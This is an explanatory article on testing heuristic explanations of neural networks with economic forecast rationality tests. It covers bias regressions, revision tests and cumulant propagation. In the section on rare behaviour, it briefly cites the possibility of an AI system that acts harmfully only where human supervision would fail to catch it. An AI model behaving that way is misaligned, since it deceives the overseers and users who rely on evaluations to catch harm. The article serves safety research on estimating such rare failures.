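# Testing heuristic explanations of neural networks with forecast rationality tests

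## Estimates that cannot be checked, and how forecasts are judged

Forecast rationality tests are statistical tests from economics that check whether anyone could have predicted a forecaster's errors, or later changes in the forecasts, from information the forecaster already had. A heuristic explanation of a neural network is an argument, short of proof, about how the network's parts produce some behaviour, and it gives a numerical estimate of that behaviour. Such estimates are most useful, and hardest to check, when measuring the true value is impractical. Forecast rationality tests might provide a check, but no published study appears to have applied them directly to heuristic explanations.

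### Networks and the quantities people want to know

A neural network is a function that a computer evaluates in stages, called layers. Each layer is a row of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. One common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron with weights 0.5 and −3 has activation 1 on the inputs 2 and 0, and activation 0 on the inputs 2 and 1.

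In the notation of Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, a network with two hidden layers is

M(x) = W⁽³⁾ φ₂( W⁽²⁾ φ₁( W⁽¹⁾ x ) ),

where x is the list of input numbers, each W is a table of weights, and each φ is an activation function that acts on every entry separately. Language models are large networks of a more elaborate design. Their input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and their output is a score for every token that might come next.

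Anyone who has a network's weights can compute every activation on one input exactly. Questions about many inputs at once are harder, such as a neuron's average activation over all inputs of some kind, or the probability that a language model will produce a particular token. The target is the quantity being estimated. The weights and the distribution of inputs determine it exactly, so it is unknown but not random.

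Computing such an average exactly is, as Wu and colleagues put it, "typically intractable", because there are too many possible inputs. The small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so there are more than 10⁴⁶ possible inputs of only ten tokens. The usual substitute is a sampled truth, which is the average of the network's results over many random inputs. Its typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, so each further decimal place requires a hundred times as many runs. This is often feasible for everyday quantities.

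Estimates of rare-event probabilities are hard to check by sampling. An event of probability p occurs about once in every 1/p inputs, and a much smaller sample will almost always contain no cases. The estimate is then zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton compared estimation methods on models of one, two and four layers, using tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. To get true values, they ran 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, for each combination of model and input distribution. The methods had a budget of 2¹⁶ runs, or 65,536. Even the larger sample would contain only about four occurrences of the rarest tokens, so the true values at that end are rough. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, work in the same range and point out that nobody could establish the true values by sampling in a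 realistic deployment.

Rare behaviour matters because some of it may be harmful. *Probabilistic Methods*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), raises the possibility of an AI system that acts harmfully only in the very rare cases where human supervision will fail to catch it. Benchmarks with small samples would miss this. Other targets cannot be measured just by running the model more times. To measure how truthful a language model is, for example, an evaluator must be able to tell its true answers from its false ones.

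### Arguments in place of measurements

Knowing a network's structure can sometimes let us estimate a probability that would take an impossible number of runs to measure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group that has developed most of the theory of heuristic explanations, gives a simple example in *Competing with sampling*. Suppose a program flags an output as catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. The probability of a flag is then 10⁻¹⁸, so seeing one would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes roughly three million.

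This estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher, and a few million runs aimed at each condition separately might not reveal this.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, turned this kind of assumption into a general rule. The rule, which they call the presumption of independence, is to assume that the average of the product of two quantities X and Y equals the product of their averages, E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y], when nothing is known about how they are related. Their first example is counting twin primes, pairs x and x + 2 that are both prime. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. Treating the two events as independent gives each pair a probability of about 1/(ln N)², and so a total of about N/(ln N)² pairs. This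 estimate can be revised to account for ways the two events are related. For example, if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. All the known corrections together raise the count by about 30%. The same reasoning gives the same first estimate for x and x + 1, but that estimate fails completely because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

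Unlike a proof, a heuristic explanation does not have to rule out further structure. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes assuming a lack of structure by default and making a best guess based on whatever structure someone has pointed out. Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE on all 256 possible settings. With no explanation, the guess for the share of TRUE outputs is one half. The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so noticing it raises the guess to 0.75. A pattern in the placement of the NOT gates raises it to about 0.78. A further pattern in the AND and OR gates shows that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, which raises the guess to 1.

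A heuristic estimator is a procedure that turns arguments like these into numbers. The standard notation is G(Y | Π), where Y is the target, written as a mathematical expression, and Π is the set of arguments supplied. G has to take proper account of the arguments it receives, but it need not find any itself. With no arguments, it still returns a default guess, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it has a valid proof.

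Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, give an example that does not involve a neural network. Let Y be the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit is treated as equally likely to be any value from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the estimate of Y is 20 × 4.5 = 90. If someone then proves that the digit for √101 is 5, the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it to 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90. After all twenty digits are proved, the estimate equals the true value, 78.

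The estimate did not approach 78 steadily. The first proof moved it away from the truth, and after four proofs it stood at 91, further off than at the start. With three digits left it was still 88.5, and the last three (0, 2 and 1) lowered it to 84, 81.5 and 78. None of this counts against the estimator. If the digits behave like independent random draws, their sum has a standard deviation of about 12.8, so an initial error of 12 is unremarkable.

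G is easy to write down in this example. A general-purpose G is still hypothetical, though narrower procedures exist, such as cumulant propagation, which estimates the distribution of activations layer by layer. There is also no adequate explanation of a large commercial model to use as G's input. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay by the center's executive director, gives the example of the share of randomly generated mathematics problems that the language model GPT-5.6 solves. Researchers can measure that share by running the model but can't yet predict it by analyzing how the model works.

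### What makes a forecast rational

Heuristic estimators can err consistently in one direction. Parulekar and Liu examined one that splits activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines them as if they were independent. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, and the method mostly overestimated on rare events. A researcher who has the true values can see this bias immediately. Economists have spent decades looking for the same bias in forecasts of inflation and output, and some of their methods don't require the true value.

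The tradition of judging forecasts goes back at least to Mincer and Zarnowitz's *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (1969), which calls a forecast "scientific" only if it is a verifiable prediction. A forecast is an estimate of a variable, usually one whose value will become known later. The error is the true value minus the forecast. The information set is everything the forecaster had available when making the forecast. A revision is the change from an earlier forecast to a later forecast of the same variable.

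A best guess is always relative to an information set. Alignment Research Center's *Research update* describes a coin whose chance of heads, p, somebody picked at random between 0 and 1 before tossing it. The probability that the coin landed heads is one half for a person who knows only this procedure, p for a person who also knows p, and 0 or 1 for a person who saw the toss. All three are right, although the coin has already landed. Similarly, 90 was a good estimate of the digit sum for someone without proofs. A person with the proof for √101 would expect that estimate to be half a point too low, but it was still a good estimate because the proof was not in its information set.

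An error that the forecaster's own information predicts is another matter. Call the target Y, the forecast F and the error e = Y − F, and suppose that, given the information set, e averages some number c other than zero. The forecaster could have announced F + c instead. The average squared error would then have been

E[(e − c)²] = E[e²] − 2c·E[e] + c² = E[e²] − c²,

which is smaller by c². A forecaster who wants small squared errors and knows c has no reason to leave it uncorrected. The only forecast that allows no such improvement is the average of Y given everything in the information set, the conditional mean, and Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, build their tests on this fact. The choice of squared error matters. An auditor who fears missing a dangerous failure may sensibly prefer estimates that lean high, and a predictable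 error is then no sign of carelessness.

Suppose an estimator in the digit example filled in 5 for each unknown digit, where 4.5 is correct. Its estimate would start at 100 instead of 90, with an average error of −10 and an expected squared error of 265 instead of 165. Each new proof would also lower the estimate by half a point on average, so anyone could predict the direction of the revisions without knowing any of the digits.

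The general statement about revisions is the law of iterated expectations. Let H′ be an information set and H a larger one that contains all of H′. Then

E[ E[Y | H] | H′ ] = E[Y | H′].

For a rational forecaster, today's expectation of tomorrow's forecast equals today's forecast, so the expected revision is zero. If a forecaster expects to raise a forecast next month, the forecast should be higher now. Probability theorists call this the martingale property when it holds along a whole sequence of forecasts.

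Christiano and colleagues ask the same of a heuristic estimator. If a set of arguments Π includes all of Π′, then G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) should equal G(Y | Π′). In the digit sum example, the estimate after the first proof is 90.5. The second proof will reveal some digit d and change the estimate to 5 + d + 81. The possible new estimates run from 86 to 95 and average 90.5. The law is a theorem for conditional expectations but only a requirement for G, and turning it into formal accuracy conditions that data could refute has proved difficult.

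Rationality in this sense is different from accuracy. Mankiw and Shapiro, in *News or Noise?*, found that the first official estimates of American gross national product were poor. When the first figure showed no growth over a quarter, one could be only 80% confident that the final annual rate would fall between −2.8% and +2.8%. Yet the revisions could not be predicted, so the statisticians had apparently made full use of the information they had. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, looked at forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, successive revisions were positively correlated, so one upward revision tended to follow another. Forecasters who absorb news too slowly would produce that pattern. Runkle and Keane, in *Are Economic Forecasts Rational?*, tested whether the errors in individual professionals' price forecasts were predictable, and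 the forecasts appeared rational.

### From economies to networks

The terms carry over to neural networks as follows.

| Economic forecasting | Explaining a neural network |
|---|---|
| Economic variable, such as output growth in a given quarter | Target, such as a neuron's average activation or the probability of an output |
| Date of the forecast | Amount of analysis behind the estimate |
| Data available by that date | Arguments and computations supplied so far |
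| New data | New argument, or more computation |
| Revision from one date to the next | Change in the estimate when the analysis grows |
| Published outcome | Exact value, or sampled truth where affordable |

The comparison with economic forecasting is inexact in two ways. First, forecasters do not choose which economic news arrives, but a person chooses which arguments to give G. Christiano and colleagues worry, for example, about an argument that computes all the positive terms of a long sum and none of the negative ones. When arguments are selected, G's revisions may be predictable even if G combines the arguments correctly. Second, economic outcomes are eventually published, though sometimes with large measurement errors, whereas an estimated probability of 10⁻¹⁸ will never have a published outcome to check it against.

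Researchers can observe an estimate's revisions and test whether they were predictable without knowing the true value. Patton and Timmermann developed tests of this kind for economic variables that are unobserved or badly measured. They acknowledge that the tests only check whether a set of forecasts is consistent with itself. If someone invented a series unrelated to the economy, forecast it perfectly rationally, and presented the results as inflation forecasts, the tests would find nothing wrong. In the digit sum example, an estimator that used the square roots of 201 to 220 by mistake would also start at 90, and its revisions would be just as unpredictable, but it would end at the sum of the wrong digits.

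## From unpredictable errors to conditions that data can refute

Christiano and colleagues tried to formalize their principle of unpredictable errors, under which an estimator should estimate its own error as zero. Some versions only relate an estimator's outputs to each other. Others concern its average error over many cases, and data can refute those.

### Estimates of an estimator's own errors

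Iterated estimation is the name for the requirement modelled on the law of iterated expectations: whenever Π contains Π₁,

G( G(Y | Π) | Π₁ ) = G(Y | Π₁).

The outer G must estimate the inner estimate, G(Y | Π), using only the arguments in Π₁, without processing the rest of Π.

Error orthogonality is a more demanding property that involves a second quantity, X. For all X and Y, and all sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

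G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0.

When an estimate of Y uses all of Π, its error should be unrelated to any estimate G(X | Π₁) that uses only a part Π₁ of Π. Otherwise, adding some multiple of G(X | Π₁) to the estimate of Y would improve it. The matching statement for conditional means, the projection law, is a theorem.

The digit sum shows why Π₁ and Π₂ must both lie inside Π. Let X be the sixth digit of √101, which is 5. If Π and Π₁ are empty, the inner estimates are 90 for Y and 4.5 for X. If Π₂ contains the proof for √101, the outer estimate of Y is 90.5, and the expression equals (90.5 − 90) × 4.5 = 2.25. If the proof is in Π₁ alone, the error Y − 90 tends to be high when the digit is high, so the expression is positive and equals the variance of a random digit, 8.25. Both results are nonzero because the proof was not in Π.

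Christiano and colleagues give two difficulties with these properties. The first is that a programmer could special-case iterated estimation by adding a rule to G that recognises any target of the form G(Y | Π), checks that the available arguments Π₁ are part of Π, and returns G(Y | Π₁). The property would then hold however bad G's other estimates were, so it is only informative if it follows from how G handles expressions in general. Requiring linearity and respect for proofs might rule out such tricks, but whether it does is an open question. Linearity means that the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. Respect for proofs means that anyone with a proof that Y is at least zero can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of Y from being negative.

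The second difficulty is self-reference. Even the simplest equation that follows from either property requires G to estimate an expression that contains G's own code. Such an equation does not determine what G should return for an ordinary target, such as a neuron's average activation, and is of little use to a researcher who has not yet written G.

An estimator can also satisfy iterated estimation without any special rule and still be biased, which is a further problem for testing. For example, the estimator that fills in 5 for every unknown digit starts at 100. After the proof for √101, its estimate will be d + 95, where d is the proved digit. Before the proof it fills in 5 for d, so its estimate of its next estimate is 100, as iterated estimation requires. The equation only compares outputs of G with each other, so measuring the digits cannot refute it. The Alignment Research Center describes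 iterated estimation and error orthogonality as primarily "soundness" conditions, which keep estimates consistent with each other.

### Accuracy over a distribution of cases

Christiano and colleagues also tried replacing the outer G with a real average, which requires a distribution of targets. In the digit example, the targets could be the digit sums for blocks of twenty consecutive whole numbers, with the starting point chosen at random. For a network, they could be the average activations of randomly chosen neurons. The only randomness is in which target is drawn.

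A predictor X is a number that the tester can compute for each case. An estimator f is accurate with respect to X, or X-accurate, if

E[ (Y − f) · X ] = 0,

where E is the average over the distribution. Three special terms build on this definition:

- **1-accuracy** is the case X = 1, so the errors average to zero.
- **Multiaccuracy** with respect to a set of predictors means accuracy with respect to each of them. The term comes from research on algorithmic fairness.
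- **Self-accuracy** is the case X = f, so the error multiplied by the estimate averages to zero.

Arguments also have to change form. "The sixth digit of √101 is 5" applies to only one block of numbers, so an argument now has to be a program that runs on every case, such as one that computes the sixth digit of the first root in each block.

A heuristic estimator must also stay accurate as arguments accumulate. It counts as X-accurate if some short set of arguments makes the condition hold, and the condition continues to hold whatever further arguments someone adds. The set has to be short because a long argument could simply compute Y. For self-accuracy, let G be the estimate from any set of arguments, and let G′ be the estimate from the same set or any larger set that contains it. The requirement is

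E[ (Y − G′) · G ] = 0.

The error after more analysis must therefore be unrelated to the estimate before it, which is the paper's formal definition. The paper's summary table swaps the two sets of arguments and multiplies the error of the earlier estimate by the later estimate. For conditional means, the average of that product is E[(G′ − G)²], which is zero only if the extra arguments never change the estimate.

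The paper illustrates the definitions with the target Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3c₂ leaves out c₁, so its error is 2c₁. This error and its product with 3c₂ both average zero, but its product with c₁ averages 2. The estimator is therefore 1-accurate and self-accurate but not c₁-accurate. The table shows the same calculation for four more estimators.

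| Estimator | Average error | Average of error × c₁ | Average of error × estimate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3c₂ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2c₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 6c₂ | 0 | 2 | −18 | 13 |
| 2c₁ + 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 10 |
| 1.5 + 1.5c₂ | −1.5 | 2 | 0 | 8.5 |

Accuracy in this technical sense does not measure how close an estimate is to the truth. The estimator 2c₁ meets all three conditions, but its mean squared error is more than twice that of 3c₂, which fails one of them. Whether an estimator passes also depends on which predictors the tester tries, and 2c₁ would fail a test that used c₂ as a predictor.

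Self-accuracy is also a test for noise. Adding independent random noise with variance s² to a self-accurate estimator doesn't change the average of error times X for any X unrelated to the noise, but it lowers the average of error times estimate from zero to −s². Christiano and colleagues insist on self-accuracy partly because it rules out needlessly noisy estimators.

Averaging over cases also helps with a problem similar to special-casing. Alignment Research Center later proposed a "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that every network has a short explanation that lets an estimator match the squared error of random sampling in about the same computing time. In the first version, the explanation could simply contain the answer. The revised version gives the network a second input, called the context, and requires good estimates on average over random contexts. The explanation can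 be only about as long as the network's list of weights, which is too short to hold a separate answer for each of a vast number of contexts.

### Why a predictable error can be reduced

An estimator is X-accurate exactly when adding a multiple of X cannot lower its mean squared error. To prove this, write e = Y − f for the error. Adding cX to the estimate, where c is any constant, changes the error to e − cX. Its average square is

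E[(e − cX)²] = E[e²] − 2c·E[eX] + c²·E[X²].

If X is always zero, f is X-accurate and adding multiples of X changes nothing. Otherwise the right-hand side is a parabola in c, with its lowest point at

c* = E[eX] / E[X²].

At c = c*, the mean squared error is lower than E[e²] by E[eX]² / E[X²]. If E[eX] is zero, then c* is zero and every other choice of c makes the estimate worse. If E[eX] is not zero, the reduction is positive, so using c* improves the estimate.

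With X = 1, the proof gives the constant correction that a forecaster with a known bias should make. With X = f, the correction rescales the estimate. For 6c₂, the formula gives c* = −18/36 = −½, which turns the estimate into 3c₂ and reduces its mean squared error from 13 to 4. The result also covers several predictors at once. If E[eX] is zero for each of them, it is zero for any weighted sum, so adding a weighted sum to the estimate cannot reduce its mean squared error either.

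A predictable error counts against an estimator only if the estimator had access to the predictor. One of the test problems in Christiano and colleagues, the permanent of a square table of numbers, illustrates this. The permanent is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. For a table with rows (a, b) and (u, v), it is av + bu. Computing it exactly is intractable for large tables.

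One heuristic argument treats the choice of column in each row as independent. The average product of one random entry from each row is (a + b)(u + v)/4. The permanent contains two products, so the estimate is

R = (a + b)(u + v)/2,

and its error is (a − b)(v − u)/2. Swapping a and b reverses the sign of the error but leaves R unchanged. If the entries are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, both orders are equally likely. The error therefore averages zero for any given set of numbers in each row, and R is accurate with respect to every predictor that ignores their order.

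The same argument applied to columns gives K = (a + u)(b + v)/2. The product of K and R's error averages ½, so K predicts that error. Since K² averages 1, the best multiple of K to add to R is ½K, which lowers the mean squared error from 1 to 0.75. An estimator that received both arguments and still returned R would therefore not be self-accurate, though this is not a defect in R as an estimate from the row argument alone.

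Linear regression can combine the two. The weighted sum of R and K with the smallest mean squared error is ⅔(R + K), and its mean squared error is ⅔. Adding any multiple of R or K would not improve it, so its error is uncorrelated with both. More generally, Christiano and colleagues prove that any heuristic estimator that merges its arguments by exact regression over the distribution is self-accurate. The exact weights can be intractable to compute in larger problems, which is one reason they gave up accuracy as a definition of a good estimator.

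### The link to the bias regression

Accuracy conditions of this kind have a close counterpart in economics. The bias regression fits a straight line to pairs of estimates and true values:

Y = α + βG + v,

where α is the intercept, β the slope, and v the part of Y that the line leaves unexplained. Over the whole distribution, the least-squares line is the one for which E[v] = 0 and E[vG] = 0. If G takes more than one value, there is exactly one such line.

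Suppose G is 1-accurate and self-accurate. Its error e = Y − G then satisfies E[e] = 0 and E[eG] = 0. Since Y = 0 + 1·G + e, the line with intercept 0 and slope 1 meets both requirements, so it is the least-squares line. Conversely, if the least-squares line has intercept 0 and slope 1, then v = Y − G. The two requirements on v become E[Y − G] = 0 and E[(Y − G)G] = 0, which are 1-accuracy and self-accuracy.

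The two accuracy conditions are therefore equivalent to an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. This follows from the definitions, although no published source appears to state it for heuristic estimators. The derivation uses self-accuracy only for one fixed set of arguments, where G′ and G are the same estimate. In economics, Mincer and Zarnowitz showed that the slope is 1 only when the forecast error is uncorrelated with the forecast, and they tested the intercept and slope conditions jointly.

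Both conditions are necessary. The estimator 6c₂ is 1-accurate but not self-accurate, and its regression line has intercept 0 and slope ½. The estimator 1.5 + 1.5c₂ is self-accurate but not 1-accurate, and its line has intercept −3 and slope 2. Its error and estimate are correlated even though their product averages zero, because neither averages zero on its own. If G is constant, the regression slope is undefined, and the tester can check only the average error.

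An estimator with a perfect regression line can still be improved. For example, 2c₁ has intercept 0 and slope 1 but ignores c₂. Mincer and Zarnowitz called forecasts "optimal" only if they had the smallest achievable error; being unbiased and efficient was not enough.

### Removing the true value

The bias regression needs the true value Y, at least approximately. Self-accuracy also implies a condition that does not involve Y. Let G be an estimate and G′ a later estimate of the same target that uses all of G's arguments and more. Self-accuracy requires both

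E[(Y − G)·G] = 0 and E[(Y − G′)·G] = 0.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

E[(G′ − G)·G] = 0.

The terms containing Y cancel, leaving a condition on the revision G′ − G, which the tester can observe in every case. If G and G′ are both 1-accurate, the same subtraction gives E[G′ − G] = 0, so the revisions average zero. Together, these two results mean that a regression of G′ on G has intercept 0 and slope 1, provided that G varies. The subtraction also gives E[(G′ − G)X] = 0 for any other predictor X if both estimates are X-accurate.

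Patton and Timmermann derive the same relation for rational economic forecasts. The covariance between an early forecast and a later one equals the variance of the early one, so the later forecast can stand in for an unobserved outcome. Deriving the relation from self-accuracy extends it to heuristic estimators, apparently for the first time.

This condition can reveal a mistake in estimating the permanent. Let G be the row estimate R, and let G′ be an estimate that also uses the column estimate K. Over random tables, R² averages 1 and RK averages ½. For the regression merge ⅔(R + K), the average of (G′ − G)·G is ⅔ × 1.5 − 1 = 0, as it should be. For the simple average ½(R + K), it is ½ × 1.5 − 1 = −¼, so a tester can detect the mistake without computing any permanents. The revisions tend to be downward when R is positive and upward when it is negative, because simple averaging pulls the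 estimates too close to zero.

The estimator that fills in 5 for each unknown digit fails too, even though it satisfies iterated estimation, because its revisions average −½ instead of zero.

The implication runs one way only. If E[(G′ − G)·G] is not zero, at least one of the two accuracy conditions must be false. If it is zero, both conditions may still be false, because

E[(G′ − G)·G] = E[(Y − G)·G] − E[(Y − G′)·G],

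and two equal errors cancel. Return to the target 2c₁ + 3c₂, and suppose that an estimator starts at 6c₂ and later moves to 2c₁ + 6c₂. The revision is 2c₁, which averages zero and is unrelated to the first estimate. Yet both estimates give c₂ twice its proper weight, and both terms on the right equal −18. The mean squared errors are 13 and 9. With the correct weight on c₂, they would have been 4 and 0.

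A nonzero result also does not show which estimate is wrong. When the simple average of R and K fails, the first estimate is sound and the merged one is wrong. If an estimator instead moves from 6c₂ to the exact value 2c₁ + 3c₂, the average of (G′ − G)·G is −18 because the first estimate is wrong. This ambiguity disappears if the later estimate is known to be exact, as in the digit sum after all twenty proofs, because then G′ = Y and the revision is the error of G.

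## Setting up the test: what is estimated, over which cases, in what order

A regression needs many estimates, but an explanation of one behaviour gives only one. Before running a test, a researcher has to choose a target, a population of cases, and an estimate ladder, which is a sequence of estimates of the same target, each using all the information used by the previous one plus some more. Cumulant propagation is a good first example because Wu and colleagues have compared its estimates with ground-truth values obtained by sampling, on networks of many sizes.

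### How cumulant propagation works

Cumulant propagation estimates a network's average output over random inputs without running the network on any of them. It is a form of activation modelling, which describes the activations in each layer by an approximate probability distribution. Cumulant propagation describes this distribution with numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, so they measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian.

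The inputs to Wu and colleagues' networks are independent standard normal numbers, so every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and all other cumulants are 0. The procedure then alternates between a step for weights and a step for activation functions.

The weight step is exact. If a layer's activations have a list of means μ and a table of covariances Σ, then multiplying them by the weights W gives sums with

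means Wμ and covariances WΣWᵀ,

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. A third-order cumulant involves three neurons at a time, so the procedure applies W three times, and so on for higher orders.

The activation step needs an approximation. At low orders, the procedure treats each weighted sum as Gaussian, with some mean m and variance s². The average activation of a ReLU neuron is then

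a = m·Φ(m/s) + s·d(m/s),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and d(t) is its density at t. A similar formula gives the variance. For the covariance between two different neurons, the procedure multiplies the covariance of their weighted sums by Φ(m/s) for each neuron, which is the probability that the neuron is active.

This product is only the first term of an infinite series in powers of the covariance. In a random network with n neurons per layer, the covariance between two different neurons is typically no larger than about 1/√n, so the later terms shrink as the network gets wider. A neuron's variance does not shrink with width, so the procedure calculates variances separately, because cutting off their series would leave an error at any width. At higher orders, a longer series expresses each cumulant after the activation function in terms of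 the cumulants before the function, and the procedure again keeps only the largest terms.

The maximum order K determines how much the procedure tracks.

| K | What the procedure tracks in each layer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every mean, and the average variance |
| 2 | Every mean, variance and covariance |
| 3 | All of these, every third-order cumulant, and one total of fourth-order cumulants |
| 4 | All of these, and every fourth-order cumulant |

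A tiny network illustrates the move from K = 1 to K = 2. It has one standard normal input x and two first-layer neurons with activations ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), each with mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. In the second layer, one neuron applies ReLU to the difference of these activations and another to their sum. The first-layer neurons are never active together, so their true covariance is −0.159. At K = 1 the procedure ignores this covariance. At K = 2 it takes the covariance of x and −x, which is −1, multiplies it by ½ once for each neuron, and estimates −0.25.

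| Second-layer neuron | Estimate at K = 1 | Estimate at K = 2 | Revision | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.329 | 0.434 | +0.104 | 0.399 |
| Sum | 0.871 | 0.803 | −0.068 | 0.798 |

Both revisions bring the estimate closer to the true value, though the first overshoots because dropping the later terms exaggerates the covariance. In a rationality test, each of these neurons would be one case.

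### Errors at each order

Wu and colleagues tested random ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using five random seeds per setting. Their sampled truth was the average over 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs. They divided each mean squared error by the variance of a single run's output. On this scale, sampling with N inputs has an error of exactly 1/N, and the sampled truth has an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

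On wide networks, the mean squared error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ, so doubling the width halves the error at K = 1 and divides it by 16 at K = 4. At width 256, with the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they fell behind sampling once K reached 4. Operation counts somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because the current code often does worse than sampling when compared by running time, according to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the simple kind of network described here).

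In an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method, Wu and colleagues took out the separate treatment of variances and other repeated-neuron terms, along with the extra total that the procedure tracks when K is odd. The error then stopped falling as the width grew, whatever the value of K.

An "augmented" version of the procedure also tracks part of the next order, which adds an intermediate rung to the ladder. A "factorized" version stores the same cumulants more compactly and returns the same estimate with less computation on wide networks, so switching to it adds no rung and produces no revision.

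### A later estimate can be worse

Raising K sometimes made the estimates worse on narrow networks, especially deep ones. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most

c_K · (L/n)ᴷ

for a network with L hidden layers, where c_K is a constant that depends only on K. If actual errors are close to this limit, raising the order by one multiplies the error by L/n and by the ratio of the two constants. When the constants grow quickly, this is an improvement only if the network is wide enough for its depth.

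In a rational sequence of estimates, the mean squared error would not rise with the order K, because an estimator that has an earlier estimate available can always keep it. If the error does rise, the estimator is using its information poorly. K measures how much work went into an estimate, and a higher K does not guarantee a better one.

A contest on the same problem has produced evidence from deeper networks. The Alignment Research Center launched it in 2026 with the competition platform AIcrowd, in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Networks in the first phase had 32 hidden layers of width 256. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of published entries, reports that one team found the gain from K = 3 shrank from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32.

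The contestant pscamillo came close to running a bias regression in *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in Gaussian-closure activation estimation*, fitting the true averages as a constant multiple of the K = 2 estimates in each of 100 networks. The multiple averaged 0.992, so the estimates were about 0.8% too high. On 12 networks, K = 2 with this correction had a mean squared error of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, against 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ for K = 3, which required about 500 times as much computation. pscamillo concludes that K = 3 improves on uncorrected K = 2 essentially by making this same correction. If so, anyone who knew the multiple could have predicted a good part of the revision from K = 2 to K = 3.

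The best methods in the first phase were mostly variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, the organisers changed the networks to width 1,024 and 16 layers. This lowers the ratio of depth to width, L/n, from 1/8 to 1/64 and makes cumulant propagation more competitive.

### When a ladder is nested

A ladder of estimates is nested if each estimator has access to the earlier estimates and everything used to make them, as with the growing sets of arguments in Christiano and colleagues. Without nesting, a predictable revision is not evidence of a mistake.

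If a tester treats the column estimate K of the permanent as a revision of the row estimate R, the average of (K − R)·R is ½ − 1 = −½. The revision looks predictable, but only because K does not use the row argument. The revision from R to the merged estimate ⅔(R + K) gives a proper test, because the merged estimate uses both arguments.

Cumulant propagation is less obviously nested. It tracks more quantities as K grows, but the K = 2 procedure does not take the K = 1 estimate as an input. A tester can still treat the estimates as nested by running every order up to K and keeping the results. By the published operation counts, K = 1 takes less than 1% as many operations as K = 2 on a network of width 256 with four hidden layers. Running both therefore takes little more compute than running K = 2 alone, so it is fair to count a failure to combine them as an inefficiency.

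A researcher can also build a ladder from individual arguments. The bottom rung could treat all neurons in a layer as independent, and each further argument could add one pair whose covariance the estimator should track. Each rung includes all the arguments below it, but choosing the order of pairs selectively could still make the revisions predictable. The tester should therefore fix the order, or a random rule for choosing it, before seeing any results.

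More detailed tracking within each layer does not always help. Suppose one layer outputs x and h(x), where h is a complicated function whose output looks random, and the next layer recomputes h(x) and checks that the two copies agree. The check always succeeds, but an activation model that describes each layer separately and treats h(x) as random loses the connection between the copies, and may give agreement a probability of only one half. The argument that the copies must agree involves both layers, so a ladder that only refines the description of single layers may never include it.

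### Choosing the cases

A test result describes the population of cases it was computed over. For Wu and colleagues, the cases are output neurons of networks with independent Gaussian weights. Their theorems cover the average error over such networks as width grows with depth fixed. The theorems don't cover trained networks, and their proofs assume polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

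The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains that training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and that a procedure tracking only the lowest orders would miss them. ARC proposes giving the estimator "advice" about which cumulants to track and updating that advice as training proceeds. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) describes a plan, not yet carried out, to detect structure as training adds it to the network, turn that structure into advice, and use the improved estimator to estimate, for example, the probability of a catastrophic failure. Each piece of advice would be an argument, so adding pieces one at a time would form a ladder for trained networks.

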